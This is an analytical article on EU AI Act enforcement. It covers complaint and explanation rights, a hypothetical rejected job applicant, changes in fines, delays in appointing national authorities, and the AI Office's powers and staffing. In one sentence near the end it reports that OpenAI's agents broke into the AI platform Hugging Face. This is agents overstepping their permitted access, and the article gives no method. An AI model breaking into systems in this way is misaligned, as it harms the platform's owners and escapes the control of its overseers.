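Article 85 of the 2024 Act lets any person or organisation, not just equality bodies and ombudsmen, complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act. This right has applied since 2 August 2026.

### What a complaint obliges an authority to do

Complainants don't have to show that the system harmed them. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that they need no special interest or legal standing. A trade union that caught an employer ignoring a hiring tool's instructions, for example, could now complain in its own name.

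Article 85 is much weaker on what happens after a complaint is filed. The amended text, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance and to handle them under their own procedures. The Market Surveillance Regulation already required both. Article 85 makes it harder for an authority to refuse a complaint, but the authority still has no duty to investigate, reply by a deadline or give reasons.

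Complainants under the GDPR can go to court if they hear nothing about their case within three months. The AI Act sets no such deadline, and it still lacks the right to a court challenge that made *Schrems* possible. Article 85 leaves other remedies intact, and some complainants may be able to challenge an inactive authority under national administrative law, depending on the country.

The legislators gave their reason for stopping there in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, the recital behind article 85, which states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. This more or less answers Kaminski's question about whether other laws fill the gap, but the answer is fair only for people who can find out what the software did to them.

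The 2026 amendment contains a stronger procedure, but only national authorities can use it. If an authority asks the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises, the Office must respond within four months and explain any refusal. A member of the public who complains to the Office about the same system has no right to a response within that time or to an explanation of a refusal.

### A rejected job applicant

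Suppose hiring software ranks a 58-year-old applicant near the bottom and the employer rejects her without an interview. Under the 2021 draft, she could have written to the market surveillance authority, but she would have had no right to complain or to an explanation.

She can now complain formally, but the authority has little to enforce, because the requirements on training data, testing and human oversight won't apply to hiring software until 2 December 2027. Before then, her complaint could succeed only if it concerned a rule already in force, for example if the software company had supplied an interview chatbot that didn't disclose it was a machine.

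From December 2027 the employer will have to tell her that it used a high-risk system in deciding about her. Article 86 will then let her demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must affect her significantly, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejection that she suspects was age discrimination should qualify. Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only listed high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027, so it probably has no practical effect until then.

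The explanation comes from the employer, not from the company that built the software. She might learn that the software gave her 31 points out of 100 and that the employer interviewed nobody below 60, but she would not learn whether the software company had tested for age bias, which she would need to know to prove discrimination.

The European Parliament and Council kept an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin. It covers everything in the Act except the prohibitions, and it lasts until a system's design changes significantly. Sellers can even keep supplying the same version to new customers. If the employer uses a hiring tool from 2026 that has barely changed, article 86 would therefore not seem to apply. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. Software companies update their products often, so many private-sector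 tools will presumably lose it sooner, but much will depend on what counts as a significant change.

Article 110 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets approved organisations enforce the Act through collective court actions. They can seek an order to stop a breach or compensation for the people it harmed. The 2026 amendment brought the start date forward by a few days, to late July 2026. But the directive on collective actions protects consumers, and a job applicant probably isn't one. Article 110 looks more useful against, say, a shopping chatbot that passes itself off as human.

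The GDPR already offers her more. She can complain to the data protection authority, sue the employer and claim compensation. If software alone made the decision, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if its recipient relies heavily on it. That reasoning could well extend to a ranking of applicants. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right, so it matters most when a recruiter looked at the ranking and then made a real choice.

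| What the applicant can do | 2021 draft | Act as amended in 2026 | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complain to a regulator | No right in the draft | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| Get a response by a deadline | No | No | Yes, within three months |
| Take the regulator to court for doing nothing | No | Only if national law allows it | Yes |
| Get an explanation from the employer | No | In practice from December 2027 | Yes, if the decision was automated |
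| Claim compensation | No | No right of her own | Yes |

### Fines

The final Act raised the maximum fine for prohibited practices and lowered the others. The figures below compare the European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) with the current article 99. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover.

| Breach | 2021 draft | 2024 Act |
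| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Data quality requirements for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The biggest change is to the maximum fine for poor training data, which was the same as for a prohibited practice in the draft but is the same as for any other breach by a provider in the 2024 Act. For a software company with €2 billion in sales that trained a hiring tool on biased data, the maximum fine fell from €120 million to €60 million.

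Small companies gained far more, because the 2024 Act holds them to the lower of the two limits. A start-up with €2 million in sales could pay at most €60,000 for the same breach, where the draft allowed €30 million. But a small firm can sell hiring software to very large employers, and €60,000 may do little to deter it. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to companies somewhat above the usual small-business threshold, except when they break a prohibition. For a company with €100 million in sales and a few hundred staff, the maximum for most breaches fell from €15 million to €3 million.

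Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million for breaching a list of duties. The list includes the employer's general duties as a deployer but leaves out the duty under article 86 to explain a decision to the job applicant. Member states must set penalties for every breach of the Act, so an employer who refuses to explain should face some penalty, but each country decides how large it is.

Governments also still decide how far to fine their own public bodies. The draft let them decide "whether and to what extent" authorities could impose such fines. The final version drops "whether", which might mean that every country must allow some fines. It could equally be a drafting change, because a government could comply by setting a very low maximum. A welfare office there that unlawfully scored claimants would risk only a small fine, although the authority could still order it to stop.

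Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year. So far, national authorities could only have fined prohibited practices or, since August 2026, breaches of the transparency rules, because they can't yet punish breaches of the high-risk requirements.

### National authorities and their staff

Article 70(3) requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure, including enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The draft contained a similar duty but did not mention technical resources or cybersecurity expertise. Neither text specifies how many staff are needed, so the Commission's estimate of 1 to 25 extra posts per country never became a legal minimum.

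The draft would have required governments to report on their authorities' resources every year, but article 70(6) requires a first report by August 2025 and another every two years. The reports go to the Commission and then to the AI Board. The article doesn't require anyone to publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell how many AI specialists an authority has.

Governments were slow to appoint the authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reported that by March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 EU countries. Three of the eight entries on the Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, carried a note that the national decision was not yet final. These were the entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia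 and Spain. The Commission warned that it could open infringement proceedings against governments that missed the deadline.

The Commission's list somewhat understates how many appointments countries had made. It had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, but the Future of Life Institute counted all four as having made their appointments by 17 June 2026. By the institute's count, nine countries had named both of the authorities that the Act requires, a market surveillance authority and a "notifying authority", which approves the private firms that certify AI systems. Another twelve had partly done so. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

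The total had probably risen by December 2026. Germany's government adopted a draft law in February, and Poland's lower house passed its bill on 11 June. Either bill could still have failed, as one did in Denmark.

The Institute counted Denmark among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 had named three market surveillance authorities. Yet a year later, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, the digital ministry was still working out who would supervise the transparency rules that had just taken effect. The previous government's bill on supervision had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Most likely, the 2025 law covered only the rules then in force, chiefly the prohibitions, and the lapsed bill would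 have covered the later ones.

Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Danes' right to complain under Article 85 had taken effect four days before the report appeared, but no authority was responsible for handling such complaints. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry also objected, saying that companies can't put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and need an authority that can advise them.

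Denmark was one of the better-prepared countries, so the count of nine is weaker evidence of working enforcement than it seems. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and reached a related conclusion. More than half of them apply the AI Act, and Schrepel argues that uneven enforcement is now a bigger challenge for the single market than diverging national rules.

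The delays also helped to postpone the Act's high-risk requirements, which were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and a year later for AI in products. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, giving companies another 16 months for listed uses and 12 for products. This was partly because technical standards were late and partly because governments had missed their own deadline for having national authorities in place. The postponement was reasonable for companies, which could hardly prepare without standards or anybody to consult, but it means the rejected applicant must wait longer for the requirements to apply.

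On 2 December 2026 new bans took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. To enforce these bans, an authority may have to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, or establish why somebody used an image generator. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought product inspectors would struggle with this kind of work.

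### What moved to the AI Office

The 2026 amendment moved some of this work from national authorities to the AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose AI models such as the ones behind chatbots. The Office became the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. It also became the only supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

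National authorities remain responsible for some systems that companies build on their own models. These are systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, systems that help run critical infrastructure or the courts, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

Hiring software is not among the exceptions, so its supervisor depends on who built it. The AI Office would supervise a company such as OpenAI if it sold a hiring tool based on its own model, but a national authority would supervise a small firm that built the tool on OpenAI's model. Either way, the employer would normally answer to the national authority, because the Office supervises users only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. The rejected applicant might therefore have to complain to the AI Office about the software and to her national authority about how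 the employer used it.

The change partly meets the objection about deepfakes. The AI Office is better placed than a toy-safety inspectorate to deal with an image generator built into a social network. But national authorities are still responsible for the people who post deepfakes professionally, and still have to identify them.

The Office has strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect and seal business premises, order a company to keep data and explain its system, and make a company's promises legally binding. It can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, including those not listed in article 99. If a company ignores its decisions, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules.

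The Office also accepts complaints from the public. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) describes an online complaints tool that the Commission opened alongside separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, affected individuals, companies and public interest organisations can use the tool, but only for systems that the Office supervises directly.

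The Office may not have enough staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, on the technology site The Next Web, that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. The whole Office is larger, but 36 people is not many for examining the most advanced models of the world's largest AI companies, and the amendment gave the Office more work that same month. The amendment also entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so what it receives depends on the next budget. The Office may borrow investigators from national authorities if they agree, but many of those authorities are short of specialists themselves.

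The Office's new powers over general-purpose models, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, began on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He also called on the Office to use its powers more actively. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

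By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether national authorities have enough staff and money, what fines they have imposed, and whether the AI Office needs more powers or resources. By then, the high-risk requirements will have applied to hiring software for eight months and will only just be starting to apply to medical devices.
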